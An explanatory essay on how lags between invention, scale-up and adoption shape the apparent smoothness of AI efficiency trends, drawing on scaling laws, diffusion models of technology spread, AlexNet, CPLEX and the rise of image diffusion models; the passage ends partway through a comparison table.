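# How delays between invention and use turn AI breakthroughs into gradual efficiency gains

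## Efficiency gains in AI and the stages between invention and impact

To train a large AI model, a computer does a vast amount of arithmetic, adjusting billions of numbers inside the model a little at a time until the model predicts its training data well. Since the early 2010s, the amount of arithmetic needed for a given level of performance has fallen steeply because researchers have found better model designs, training procedures and data. Better chips make each operation cheaper but do not reduce the number of operations. People in the field call this reduction in arithmetic *algorithmic progress* or, more broadly, *software progress*. *AI software progress*, a running collection of measurements by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses the broader term to cover all three kinds of improvement.

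Inventions happen at specific times. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, appeared in a paper in June 2017. But the efficiency trend usually appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means that efficiency multiplies by about the same factor every year. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes a decade of steady exponential improvement and credits it largely to the combined effect of many small changes, rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Many small inventions can produce a straight line because no single one is large enough to be visible in the trend.

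The steady trend in efficiency may also come from a few large inventions that each take years to deliver their full gain. Somebody has to fix the first version, write fast code for it, and risk a big training run on it, and then other developers have to copy it. The gradual gains from several such inventions would overlap and add up to a steady trend. The two explanations are compatible, but working out how much each contributes requires being exact about what the trend measures.

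### Compute, loss and compute-equivalent gain

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it at about six operations per parameter per token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments that make up its training text. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes roughly 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

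*Loss* measures a model's prediction error on text, so lower is better. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over all positions.

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula for how loss falls as training compute, model size or data grows. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that, for a well-chosen model size, loss L falls as a power of compute C:

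L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant. With both axes logarithmic, this is a straight line. The exponent is tiny, though, so the returns look meagre. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, or about 0.966, a cut of 3.4 percent. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times the compute, about a million-fold, if the formula held that far. It probably wouldn't: *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, adds a floor that the loss approaches but never crosses, and treats the law as a local fit whose slope can differ from one setting to another.

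With returns like these, a method that saves compute is worth a lot. Its *compute-equivalent gain* is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to reach the same performance. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the calculation for techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, but the recipe is general:

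1. Train a model with compute C by the old method and measure its performance.
2. Spend the same C with the new method and measure the (better) performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match that better performance.
4. The gain is C′/C.

Suppose the old method reaches a loss of 3.00 with 10²¹ FLOP. A new method with a gain of 2 reaches the same loss with 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If a developer uses the full 10²¹ FLOP with the new method, the loss falls to what the old method would have reached with 2 × 10²¹, which is about 2.90 by Kaplan and colleagues' exponent. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain over a fixed older method. For the run that used 10²¹ FLOP, it is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, although the chips performed only half that many operations.

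Multiplying the gains of separate inventions can overstate their combined effect. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured a series of improvements one at a time in small models. The product of the individual gains was 21.7×, but the measured gain from using the improvements together was 7.9×.

They also drop the assumption that a method has one fixed gain, and instead use a *scale-dependent gain*, which varies with the compute at which it is measured. For example, a method might hypothetically have a gain of 2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 8 at 10²². A developer whose training compute grew a hundredfold between those levels would then see the method's gain quadruple without any new invention. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models (the leading models at any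 given date) at 5× a year since 2020. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes a little under three years.

### How fast efficiency has improved

Two model designs come up repeatedly in measurements of the trend. The older is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, whose central ideas *xLSTM* (2024) dates to the 1990s. An LSTM works through a text one token at a time and carries a memory forward, with learned "gates" that control what the memory keeps and drops. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so the computer can't process all the positions in a training text at once.

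The transformer removes the step-by-step memory. It uses an operation called attention to compute, for each token, a weighted mix of information from the other tokens in the passage, and during training it does this for all positions in parallel. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design, which set a single-model record in English-to-French translation after three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors.

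*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known measurement of the overall trend. Ho and colleagues collected over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, all on a few standard text collections. They estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year, much faster than the two-year doubling that Moore's law describes for hardware.

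Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023, they estimate a total gain of around 22,000×, against roughly a million-fold growth in physical compute. They are rightly wary of the 22,000× figure. No comparison in their data directly shows a gain that large, and small changes in the rate make a big difference to the total: a halving time of 8.4 months over nine years would give closer to 7,000×. The study is also dated, since it stops in 2023, and it covers only *pre-training*, the initial and traditionally the most expensive phase, in which a model learns from a huge mass of text.

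The same study makes the puzzle concrete. Ho and colleagues put the transformer's own compute-equivalent gain at 7.2×, with an interval from 3.3× to 45.7×. At the general rate of progress, a gain of 7.2× takes two years to accumulate. So if the whole of it had arrived with the paper in June 2017, the efficiency line should have jumped by two years' worth of progress at that point. (Their fitted formula assumes a constant yearly rate, which raises the separate question of whether such a jump could have shown up at all.)

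Later estimates are mostly higher and vary more. Anson Ho, one of the study's two lead authors, reviewed the literature again in February 2026 in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion essay in Epoch AI's newsletter that does not represent Epoch AI's own position. Ho concludes that software progress is several-fold a year, with a best guess of 10× across all phases of training and an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. The error bars on published pre-training estimates range from about 1.1× to 300× a year.

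The range of estimates is so wide because developers often don't disclose their training compute, and models reach the top score on each benchmark too soon for it to track a long trend. The estimates also depend heavily on statistical assumptions. Ho accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism that the 2024 study treated all developers as equally good at any one time, and that correcting for this might make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower.

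The estimates also measure somewhat different things. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16× to 60× a year for 2023 to 2025, but it includes gains made after pre-training and follows whichever model reaches a given capability with the least compute so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives 2× to 6× a year, citing a 2024 study. The evidence seems to support only a very uncertain estimate of several-fold gains a year.

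*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modelled whether AI research could keep accelerating by itself with no additional chips or people. The result varied with the pace of efficiency progress, which is uncertain. Research kept accelerating in 85 percent of simulations in the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress, but in no simulations in the fifth with the slowest.

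### The stages an invention passes through

An invention typically has to go through six stages between the idea and its full effect, though the stages can overlap.

1. First paper. Researchers publish the idea, usually with evidence from small models. This is the date that histories attach to the invention.

2. Workable version. The first version may be unstable, slow or simply worse than the established method. Other researchers, or the same ones, repair it until it wins.

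3. Software and hardware support. A method can save arithmetic on paper and still run slowly, because existing chips and code libraries suit the older method. Faster code does not by itself lower the FLOP count, but it often decides whether anyone can afford to use the new method.

4. Training at scale. A developer commits a large budget to a model that includes the technique. This is a gamble, since small experiments are an unreliable guide. Ho's essay in Epoch AI's newsletter quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." The opposite happens as well: training a model to reason at length before answering would plausibly have been wasted on the small models of 2019.

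5. Adoption by other developers. The first large model to include a technique marks its *first use*. *Standard use* comes when most new large models include it, and the gap between the two can be long, particularly if the first developer keeps the details secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes a 7.5× efficiency gain to progress that developers share, but finds differences between developers of up to 61× in the compute needed for the same capability. Part of what separates them is proprietary, and the study concludes that techniques may spread more slowly than people often assume.

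6. Use by the public. The technique reaches people through a product, and they change how they work because of it.

These stages affect the efficiency trend in different ways. Fixing problems in a method can increase its efficiency gain, and so can larger training runs if the gain depends on scale. Adoption increases the number of models that have the gain, so it raises the average model's efficiency more than the best model's. Public use changes neither the size of the gain nor the number of models that have it.

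The transformer took almost five and a half years to go from paper to mass public use. It worked from the start, and the 2017 paper reported better translations with a fraction of the usual training compute. Transformers trained at a much larger scale drew wide attention in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Mass public use began when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com editors, 2025) gives this date, along with GPT-3's year and size.

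### Training efficiency and use in the economy

Public use kept growing. AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported the company's claim in July 2026. By early November, an OpenAI executive gave a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million of them gained in two months, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Gaining those users did not change the number of FLOP needed to reach a given loss, and a developer can halve the FLOP needed for its next model without users noticing.

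An invention has two lags after it, one until models train more efficiently and one until the wider economy uses those models, and the two can differ by years. The puzzle of the straight line is about training efficiency, so what follows is mainly about that too. The economy affects training efficiency mostly through revenue from users, which helps pay for larger training runs, and larger runs bring out any gains that depend on scale.

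Genewein and colleagues cite falls of 5× to 10× a year since 2023 in the price developers charge to run a finished model at a fixed benchmark score. Those falls combine better algorithms with cheaper hardware, more efficient serving and price competition, so they can't be used to measure the efficiency of training.

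## When a delay turns a sudden gain into a gradual one

Suppose a new method cuts the training compute needed to reach any given loss by a factor of ten, but developers ignore it for five years and then all switch to it on the same day. The efficiency trend would still show a tenfold jump, but five years later than if everyone had switched on the day the paper came out. A wait like this, after which the whole gain arrives at once, is a *pure delay*.

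If the developers instead switch one after another over five years, the average efficiency of new models climbs a little with each switch, and the chart shows a slope instead of a jump. A gain's *spread* is the time from when it begins to arrive until it has fully arrived. Only spread smooths a trend, so a long gap between a famous paper and its full effect is weak evidence of gradual progress. A technique can have no effect for twenty years and then produce its whole gain within a year.

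### A tenfold gain, adopted quickly and slowly

Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up, and slows again when few holdouts remain. The standard formula for this S shape is the logistic curve:

f(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−kt))

Here f is the share of new models that use the method, t is the time in years before or after the halfway point, and k sets the speed of adoption. The curve follows from assuming that people pick up the method from those who already use it. The pace of adoption then depends on both the number of users and the number of people who don't yet use it, and it peaks when the two are equal.

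The formula has worked well outside AI. In the lecture slides *Technology Diffusion*, Stokey (2018) describes Zvi Griliches's 1957 study of hybrid corn in the United States. Regions adopted the new corn at very different speeds, but a logistic curve fitted adoption well within each region.

For a tenfold gain, the base-10 logarithm of a new model's relative efficiency is 0 without the method and 1 with it, so the average across new models is f(t). If f rises by x over a year, typical efficiency grows by a factor of 10^x.

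Going from 10 percent adoption to 90 percent takes about 4.4/k years. If that takes one year, average log efficiency rises by 0.8 in the year of fastest adoption, which is a factor of 10^0.8, or about 6.3. If it takes four years, the share of models with the method rises from 36.6 to 63.4 percent in the year of fastest adoption. Average log efficiency then rises by 0.268, which is a factor of 10^0.268, or about 1.85.

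| Time from 10% to 90% adoption | Models that switch in the busiest year | Efficiency growth in the busiest year |
|---|---|---|
| None (all at once) | 100% | 10× |
| 1 year | 80% | 6.3× |
| 2 years | 50% | 3.2× |
| 4 years | 27% | 1.85× |
| 8 years | 14% | 1.37× |

The total gain is tenfold in every row. With four-year adoption, efficiency grows by factors of about 1.26, 1.60, 1.85, 1.60 and 1.26 in the five middle years, and the earliest and latest adopters account for the rest.

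Other progress goes on in the meantime. If everything else improves efficiency by 2.7× a year, which is Ho and colleagues' central estimate for language models, then the busiest year comes to 27× when all developers switch together and to 5× when adoption takes four years. A year at 27× would stand out in almost any data. A year at 5× might not. (The four years is an assumption for the sake of the example, not a measurement of how fast AI developers adopt things.)

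### Many inventions at once

A single invention with a four-year spread still leaves a bump in the trend. With several inventions, the bumps overlap, and a short derivation shows how smooth the total is.

1. Inventions arrive at random, independently of each other, at an average rate of r per year. (Mathematicians call this a Poisson process.)
2. Each invention eventually adds an amount g to the logarithm of efficiency. It does so evenly over W years, which means g/W per year while it lasts.
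3. At any moment, the inventions still adding to efficiency are those that arrived in the past W years. Their number averages rW. For a Poisson process the variance of such a count equals its mean, so the standard deviation is √(rW).
4. The growth rate of log efficiency is this number times g/W. Its mean is rW × g/W = rg, and its standard deviation is √(rW) × g/W.
5. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the typical variation as a fraction of the mean: 1/√(rW).

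The long-run average growth rate does not depend on W, so a longer spread reduces only the variation around that average. If a major invention arrives every two years on average (r = 0.5) and its gain takes two years to come in, the growth rate typically differs from its mean by 100 percent of the mean. With a spread of eight years, it typically differs by 50 percent. Because the variation falls with the square root of the spread, halving it requires a spread four times as long.

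The formula gives the growth rate at a given moment. Growth totalled over a calendar year is slightly smoother, by about 4 percent when W is four years. For a pure delay, W is zero and the formula doesn't apply, but direct calculation shows that the yearly totals vary by 1/√r, or 141 percent in the example, however long the delay is. Giving each invention a different, random delay doesn't smooth the totals either, because the inventions already arrive at random dates and adding random waits leaves the dates just as random.

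r and W appear only as a product, which is the more awkward result for the explanation by delays. Twenty small inventions a year, each with a spread of about ten weeks (W = 0.2), give rW = 4. So does one big invention every two years with a spread of eight years. If each big invention is 40 times as large as a small one on the logarithmic scale, both cases have the same average growth and the same variation around it. The smoothness of the efficiency trend therefore doesn't show whether the progress came from many small inventions or from a few large ones that took years to spread.

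The two worlds do differ in how long periods of fast or slow growth last. With an eight-year spread, most of the inventions that drive growth this year will also drive it next year, so a fast year tends to follow a fast year. If the spread is W years, the correlation between growth rates τ years apart is 1 − τ/W for any τ up to W, or 0.875 for rates one year apart when W is eight. With a ten-week spread, the correlation between rates one year apart is zero. A long, clean record of growth rates could distinguish the two worlds, but the record for language models covers little more than a decade and is very noisy.

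### The average model and the best model

Everything so far concerns the average of all new models. Slow adoption smooths that average because some new models have the method and others don't. It doesn't smooth the frontier in this way, because the frontier contains no such mixture.

If the first developer to use the method already has the best model, the frontier jumps tenfold as soon as its next model arrives, even with the same four-year adoption curve. Other developers may take years to adopt the method, but doing so only brings them closer to the leader and doesn't advance the frontier.

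The jump can be smaller or later if the first adopter isn't the leader. A developer with a twentieth of the leader's training compute reaches only half of the leader's effective compute with the new method, so the frontier doesn't move. A developer with a fifth of the leader's compute overtakes it by a factor of two, and the frontier rises by another factor of five when the old leader adopts the method. Splitting one jump into two makes progress somewhat smoother, but still far from a straight line.

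One invention can raise the frontier gradually only if its gain grows after the first use, as developers fix flaws in the method or use it in larger training runs.

The distinction affects which measurements slow adoption could explain. Ho and colleagues fitted their trend to models from many developers, so gradual adoption could have smoothed it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's estimate follows only the most efficient model at each capability level, so a single early adopter can move it.

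### The same argument in economics

Economists face a similar puzzle because important technologies arrive irregularly, but output in rich countries follows a fairly smooth trend, with booms and recessions around it. To study the booms and recessions, economists first have to specify the trend. In the 1980s and 1990s, they often modeled it as a random walk, where a random shock in each period immediately and permanently raises or lowers output.

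Lippi and Reichlin (1994), in *Diffusion of Technical Change and the Decomposition of Output*, argued that a random walk makes no sense as a trend meant to represent productivity growth, because new technology takes time to spread. They replaced the instant response with an S-shaped one and estimated the model on quarterly US data from after the Second World War. It fitted as well as the standard model, with a simpler specification. The S-shaped response is therefore believable, but the data did not rule out the instant one.

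The closest parallel to the AI case is Rotemberg's (2003) *Stochastic Technical Progress, Smooth Trends, and Nearly Distinct Business Cycles*, which models an economy where technical progress is random but new technology spreads at realistically slow rates. Rotemberg took the GDP series that the model generates, added temporary fluctuations like those of a business cycle, and fitted a smooth trend to the sum. After he subtracted the trend, what remained had little to do with technical progress, because the trend had absorbed almost all the effects of the randomly timed inventions. The model shows that slow diffusion is enough to hide random inventions in a smooth trend, but not how much of the real trend's smoothness comes from diffusion.

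Using US data on individual products, Jovanovic and Lach found in *Diffusion Lags and Aggregate Fluctuations* that a new product gains only 4.3 percent of its potential market each year. At that constant rate, filling the market takes about 23 years. They also found that product quality varies widely, with a standard deviation equal to 56 percent of the mean.

In the formula above, unequal gains multiply the variation by √(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the gains divided by their mean. If the gains from inventions were as unequal as the quality of these products, c would be 0.56 and the variation would rise by only 15 percent. A spread of 23 years instead of one would cut the variation by almost 80 percent. Slow diffusion therefore reduces the variation far more than unequal quality increases it. Accordingly, Jovanovic and Lach's model explained only the slow movements in output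 per person in the G7 countries.

Their revised version, *Product innovation and the business cycle*, compared the model with US output and found that the model predicted too much persistence at long lags. Output depended less on its distant past than slow diffusion implies. This is essentially the test that could distinguish a few slow inventions from many quick ones, and the US data did not clearly support the slow inventions. The paper also found, to its authors' surprise, that the speed of diffusion has "huge level effects" but plays only a minor role in shaping the business cycle. The level effects fit the derivation, in which a gain that comes in over W years arrives W/2 years late on average. Slower diffusion therefore holds output permanently below where it would have been, even if the growth rate is the same.

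Even when a technology spreads slowly, some of its economic effects can be sudden. *Technology Innovation and Diffusion as Sources of Output and Asset Price Fluctuations* estimated a model with costly adoption on data from after 1984, and attributed nearly a third of the variation in output over the business cycle to innovation shocks. In this model, news of better growth prospects makes people work more hours before the technology spreads, so hours and stock prices can jump while productivity rises smoothly.

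I expect the economists' argument to apply to the average AI model, because that average, like national output, combines many adopters and non-adopters. It doesn't apply to the frontier. The economists' spreads are also very long. A 23-year spread would be about twice as long as the whole record of language-model efficiency.

### Convolutional networks and the ImageNet contest

A convolutional network is a neural network for images that applies the same small set of learned filters at every position in the picture. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one to read handwritten digits in 1989. For the next two decades, most computer vision researchers instead designed by hand the features a program should look for. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, three pioneers of neural networks, as saying that the mainstream had "largely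 forsaken" convolutional networks until 2012.

What changed in 2012 was the result of an annual contest. ImageNet is a huge collection of labelled photographs, and from 2010 teams competed to sort a subset of them into 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million images to train on. A program could make five guesses per image, and its error rate was the share of images for which all five were wrong. Nobody entered a deep neural network in 2010 or 2011. In 2012 one team did. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered the network now known as AlexNet and got an error rate of 16.4 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. (Their own paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, gives 15.3 percent, for a version that also trained on extra images.)

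*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) lists every team's result, so we can compare the best teams with the middle of the field. The medians below come from those lists.

| Year | Teams | Best error rate | Median error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 28.2% | 58.3% |
| 2011 | 4 | 25.8% | 33.5% |
| 2012 | 6 | 16.4% | 27.1% |
| 2013 | 18 | 11.7% | 17.7% |

The medians for the early years are based on very few teams, and the fall from 2010 to 2011 probably has a lot to do with which teams entered. In 2012 the best error rate fell by a factor of 1.57, while the median team was still using the old methods. In 2013 the vast majority of teams used convolutional networks, and the median fell by a factor of 1.53. After a wait of 23 years, teams adopted the networks so quickly that the median error rate fell almost as much as the best had the year before.

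*Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, a case study by the research group AI Impacts, estimates that AlexNet's jump equaled three to six years of progress at the earlier rate. The estimate is three years if progress is measured by the error rate itself, four by its logarithm and six by its reciprocal. None of these figures is solid, because the earlier rate comes from just two contests.

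*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives winning error rates for the years after AlexNet of 6.7 percent in 2014, 3.57 percent in 2015 and 2.25 percent in 2017. The drop in percentage points was by far the biggest in 2012, AlexNet's year, but the error rate fell by larger factors in 2014 (1.75) and 2015 (1.88). On a logarithmic scale, AlexNet therefore looks like the start of a much steeper line, and the 2012 drop barely stands out from the rest of that line.

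The full advantage was not yet available in 1989. In a prologue to a later reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton explain that deep networks needed far more labelled data and computation than anyone had in the 1980s. Until shortly before 2012, labelled image collections typically held tens of thousands of pictures. The team trained AlexNet on 1.2 million pictures for five to six days, using two graphics cards and code they had written specially for them. AlexNet also used a simpler type of artificial neuron that, in a small test, learned six times as fast as the usual type.

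So the advantage of convolutional networks had probably been growing for years as data and chips improved, but the contest results didn't show it while the networks were losing or absent. It appeared when a team entered one good enough to win by a wide margin. If someone had entered a weaker network in 2010 or 2011, the same progress might have looked more gradual. However, the contest measured error without regard to how much computing each entry used, so the drop in error isn't a compute-equivalent gain.

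### Thirty years of theory in one software release

Integer programming is a cleaner case because the measurements were made with the hardware held fixed. An integer program is a problem of finding the best plan under a set of constraints when some of the choices must be whole numbers. An early application was choosing which British coal mines to close, where each mine had to either close or stay open. Companies solve such problems with commercial software called solvers.

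Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, describes a long gap between theory and practice. The basic method in commercial solvers dated from the 1960s and early 1970s. The solver first allows fractional answers, which makes the problem much easier, and then splits it into cases until the answers come out whole. From the mid-1960s to the late 1990s, mathematicians steadily produced ideas for improving this method. A central one was the cutting plane, an extra constraint that excludes fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones. Two research teams modified commercial solvers to show that such ideas worked on real problems that had seemed intractable. The commercial products still didn't adopt them, and got faster only because computers and the underlying routines for fractional problems did.

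Then the developers of CPLEX, a leading solver that Bixby had created, put as many ideas from the backlog as possible into version 6.5, which Bixby dates to 1998. In late 2007 Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX, going back to its first integer-programming release in 1991, on 1,892 real-world problems and on identical machines, and compared how long consecutive versions took. Version 6.5 was more than ten times as fast as its predecessor. The next-largest improvement, from an earlier release, was nearly 5.5×. Multiplied together, the improvements from all the releases came to more than 29,000×.

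Bixby had an obvious stake in the product, but the set-up was good, and better chips can't easily explain the result. Here the delay created a jump rather than just postponing one. The ideas had arrived one at a time over some thirty years, and users would have seen gradual improvement if developers had added each idea to the solvers as it appeared. Instead, developers added them all in the same software release, so users got the improvement all at once.

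Events that happen at random stay just as random if each is delayed by a different random amount, but they bunch together if they all wait for the same moment. This bunching could happen in AI if developers saved up a year or two of research findings for one large training run. The efficiency of their released models would then improve in steps even if research progress was steady.

Even so, the jump is modest compared with the overall trend. A total gain of 29,000× over sixteen years averages about 1.9× a year. A tenfold gain equals three and a half to five years of progress at the average rate, depending on whether the average includes the jump. That is about the same as for AlexNet.

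### How often technologies jump

Two cases picked because they ended in a jump can't show how common jumps are. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on AI Impacts' attempt to count jumps across 37 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct. The project measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress. They include the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Another five clearly brought between ten and a hundred years.

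Transatlantic flight is a good example of a hidden gain. Aeroplanes got faster year by year after 1903, but ships kept the record for crossing the Atlantic because no plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles in one go. Once a plane had enough range, in 1919, it crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so sixteen years of gradual improvement in speed showed up in the record on a single day. Convolutional networks seem to have been in much the same position before 2012, except that they lacked data and computing power rather than range.

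About 32 percent of the trends had at least one of the century-sized jumps. Grace notes that this is at best an upper bound for technology in general, because the project chose many of its trends on the suspicion that they contained a jump. The LessWrong essay *a prior for technological discontinuities* separately found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. If only a third of those passed a stricter test like AI Impacts', as the essay tentatively assumes, the share would be 8 percent.

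Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with lasting changes in growth rate. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. ImageNet fits the pattern, since errors fell much faster after AlexNet than before it.

Under the method in AI Impacts (2019), if a trend stands still for a hundred years and then makes up all the expected progress at once, the jump doesn't count as a discontinuity. So the survey leaves out one of the simplest ways for a long delay to end in a jump.

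The ten-year threshold for a discontinuity also becomes very hard to meet when a field moves fast. AlexNet falls short of it, and so would CPLEX 6.5. At Ho and colleagues' rate for language models, ten years of progress is an efficiency gain of about 20,000×, and even the transformer was worth only two years of progress. An AI invention could cut the compute needed to train a model tenfold overnight and still not count as a discontinuity.

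## Weak first versions: diffusion models and reasoning models

Many inventions start out worse than the established method, leaving plenty of room for later improvements that can raise the frontier gradually. Anyone who tracks only the best result misses the new method's progress until it beats the old record, and even then sees only the part of the latest improvement that exceeds that record.

Diffusion models, which generate images, are a good test of this because researchers published nearly every step in their development. From 2019, they also measured most steps with the same score on the same sets of pictures.

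### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. Training repeats three steps:

1. Take a real image x₀ and mix it with random noise ε. At noise level t, the mixture is x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε, where a_t falls from almost 1 (nearly all image) to almost 0 (nearly all noise) over, typically, 1,000 levels.
2. Give a neural network the mixture and the number t, and have it guess ε.
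3. Adjust the network to shrink the squared difference between its guess and the real ε.

To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, and the program removes a small part of it and adds a little fresh noise. This repeats until an image remains. With 1,000 noise levels, one image takes 1,000 passes through the network.

The established method was the generative adversarial network (GAN), introduced in 2014, which trains two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into an image in a single pass, and a discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The generator improves by learning to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. GANs are fast and produce sharp images, but training is often unstable, and they tend to miss some of the variety in the data.

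Researchers usually compare the two by Fréchet inception distance, or FID. They run real images and (usually) 50,000 generated ones through an image-recognition network and record the network's internal features for each picture. FID is the distance between the two sets of features, calculated from their means μ and covariances Σ:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID is better, and a perfect match gives 0. Differences of a few percent mean little. *Jumping up and down* (2026), a paper on a related kind of model, reports that a reproduction of a well-known 2022 diffusion model scored 2.09, compared with 1.97 for the original. *Beyond Single Tokens* (2026) describes FID as flawed but still one of the better measures available.

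### What changed between 2015 and 2022

*Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea of destroying an image with noise and learning to reverse the process. FID didn't exist yet, but on a measure in bits, where higher is better, the model scored 317 on handwritten digits, against 325 for a GAN and 349 for a perfect model. It therefore started close behind on an easy task. It set a record on artificial pictures of overlapping circles but did less well on photographs, and for several years little seems to have come of the method.

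Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, developed a similar method from a different starting point. Their network estimated the "score", the direction in which to change a picture to make it more probable. Such estimates are unreliable far from any real picture, which is where generation starts. So they added noise to the training images at ten strengths, trained one network on all ten, and generated pictures by following its directions from the strongest noise to the weakest. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs, the model got an FID of 25.32, which was far from the best, but set a record on an older measure, the inception score.

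Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that the two approaches are closely equivalent. (This is Jonathan Ho, not the Anson Ho who studies algorithmic progress.) They had the network predict the noise, as in the steps above, and simplified the training loss. The original loss put a lot of weight on images with barely any noise. Dropping the coefficients that set this weighting shifted training toward the harder cases and cut FID on CIFAR-10 from 13.51 to 3.17, roughly a fourfold improvement.

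In November 2020, *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Kingma and colleagues) treated the noising as a continuous process instead of a series of steps, so standard numerical solvers could be used to generate images. Together with changes to the network, this brought FID down to 2.20.

GANs still did better on larger and more varied photographs. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), both at OpenAI, suspected that this was because researchers had spent years refining the networks inside GANs, and because GANs could give up some variety in exchange for better individual pictures. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore tuned the diffusion model's network, partly with components from a leading GAN called BigGAN, and added a technique called classifier guidance. At each denoising step, a separate classifier calculates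 how to make the picture look more like, say, a corgi, and the program changes the picture that way.

On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, guidance cut the tuned diffusion model's FID from 10.94 to 4.59, moving it ahead of the best version of BigGAN, which had 6.95. Adding a second model that enlarged smaller pictures lowered FID to 3.94. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) describes a variant that needs no classifier because it mixes the diffusion model's own estimates with and without the label.

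The next problem was how much computation diffusion models needed. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained a network to compress images, typically by a factor of four or eight on each side, and then ran the noising and denoising process on the compressed version. A decoder turns the result back into a full picture in one pass. When they trained models on ImageNet for the same number of steps, the one with eightfold compression had an FID 38 points lower than the one without compression. They also connected the denoising network to a text encoder through attention, so a written description could guide the picture.

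Products followed in 2022. OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 in April. Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model that anyone could download, came out in August, a little over seven years after the 2015 paper.

### The margin at the crossover

The table compares each diffusion record with the best GAN score that these papers list for the same pictures at about the same time. The CIFAR-10 scores are for models that don't use the category labels. LSUN bedrooms is a collection of bedroom photographs, here at 256 by 256 pixels.

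| Date | Pictures | Best diffusion FID | Best GAN FID | Who led, and by what factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | CIFAR-10 | 25.32 | 12.42 | GAN, 2.04 |
| June 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 3.17 | 3.26 | Diffusion, 1.03 |
| November 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 2.20 | 2.92 | Diffusion, 1.33 |
| June 2020 | LSUN bedrooms | 4.90 | 2.35 | GAN, 2.09 |
| May 2021 | LSUN bedrooms | 1.90 | 2.35 | Diffusion, 1.24 |
| December 2021 | LSUN bedrooms | 1.90 | 1.52 | GAN, 1.25 |
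| May 2021 | ImageNet, 128 pixels | 2.97 | 3.36 | Diffusion, 1.13 |
| May 2021 | ImageNet, 256 pixels | 3.94 | 6.95 | Diffusion, 1.76 |
| February 2022 | ImageNet, 256 pixels | 3.60 | 2.30 | GAN, 1.57 |

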